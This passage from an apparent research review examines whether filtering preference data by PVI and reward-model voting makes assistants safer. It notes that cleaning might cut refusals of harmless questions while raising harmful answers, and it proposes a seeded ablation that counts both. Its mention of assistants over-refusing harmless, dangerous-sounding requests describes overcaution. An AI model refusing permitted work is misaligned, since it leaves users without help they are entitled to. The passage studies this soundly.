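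The last column is more relevant to an audit. Models trained on only the lowest-PVI tenth of OCNLI or CMNLI scored well below the 33% expected from guessing. As with the lowest tenths of HH-RLHF, this shows that the low-PVI labels contradict the usual pattern, but it doesn't show that they are mistakes.

### Refusals and harmful answers

Higher average rewards and win rates don't necessarily mean safer behaviour. AlpacaEval tests how well a model follows general instructions. PrefCleanBench includes harmful requests, but Yeh and Li asked GPT-4o for a single score from 1 to 10 covering harmlessness, helpfulness and detail. The large gain on PKU-SafeRLHF could therefore reflect fewer harmful answers, fuller answers to harmless questions, or both. The HH-RLHF experiment by Wang, Zheng and colleagues gives more direct evidence, since GPT-4 clearly preferred their corrected assistants on 100 harmful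 prompts, but a preference between two responses doesn't show how often either assistant gave dangerous help.

Cleaning could make a model refuse fewer harmless questions but answer more harmful ones. This may happen if the reward models favour complying with contested requests, as a language-model judge did in the study by Zhang and colleagues, because majority voting would then remove many of the pairs in which annotators chose a refusal. The six voting reward models scored between 90% and 94% on RewardBench's safety questions, so they handle most clear cases correctly, but any bias they share would matter on borderline requests.

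A developer could test this by training one model on the full dataset, one without the lowest-scoring 20% of pairs, and one without a random 20%, each with several seeds, and then counting harmful answers to dangerous requests and refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous. To show a benefit, removing the low-scoring pairs would have to lower one count without raising the other, and lower it by more than removing random pairs does.
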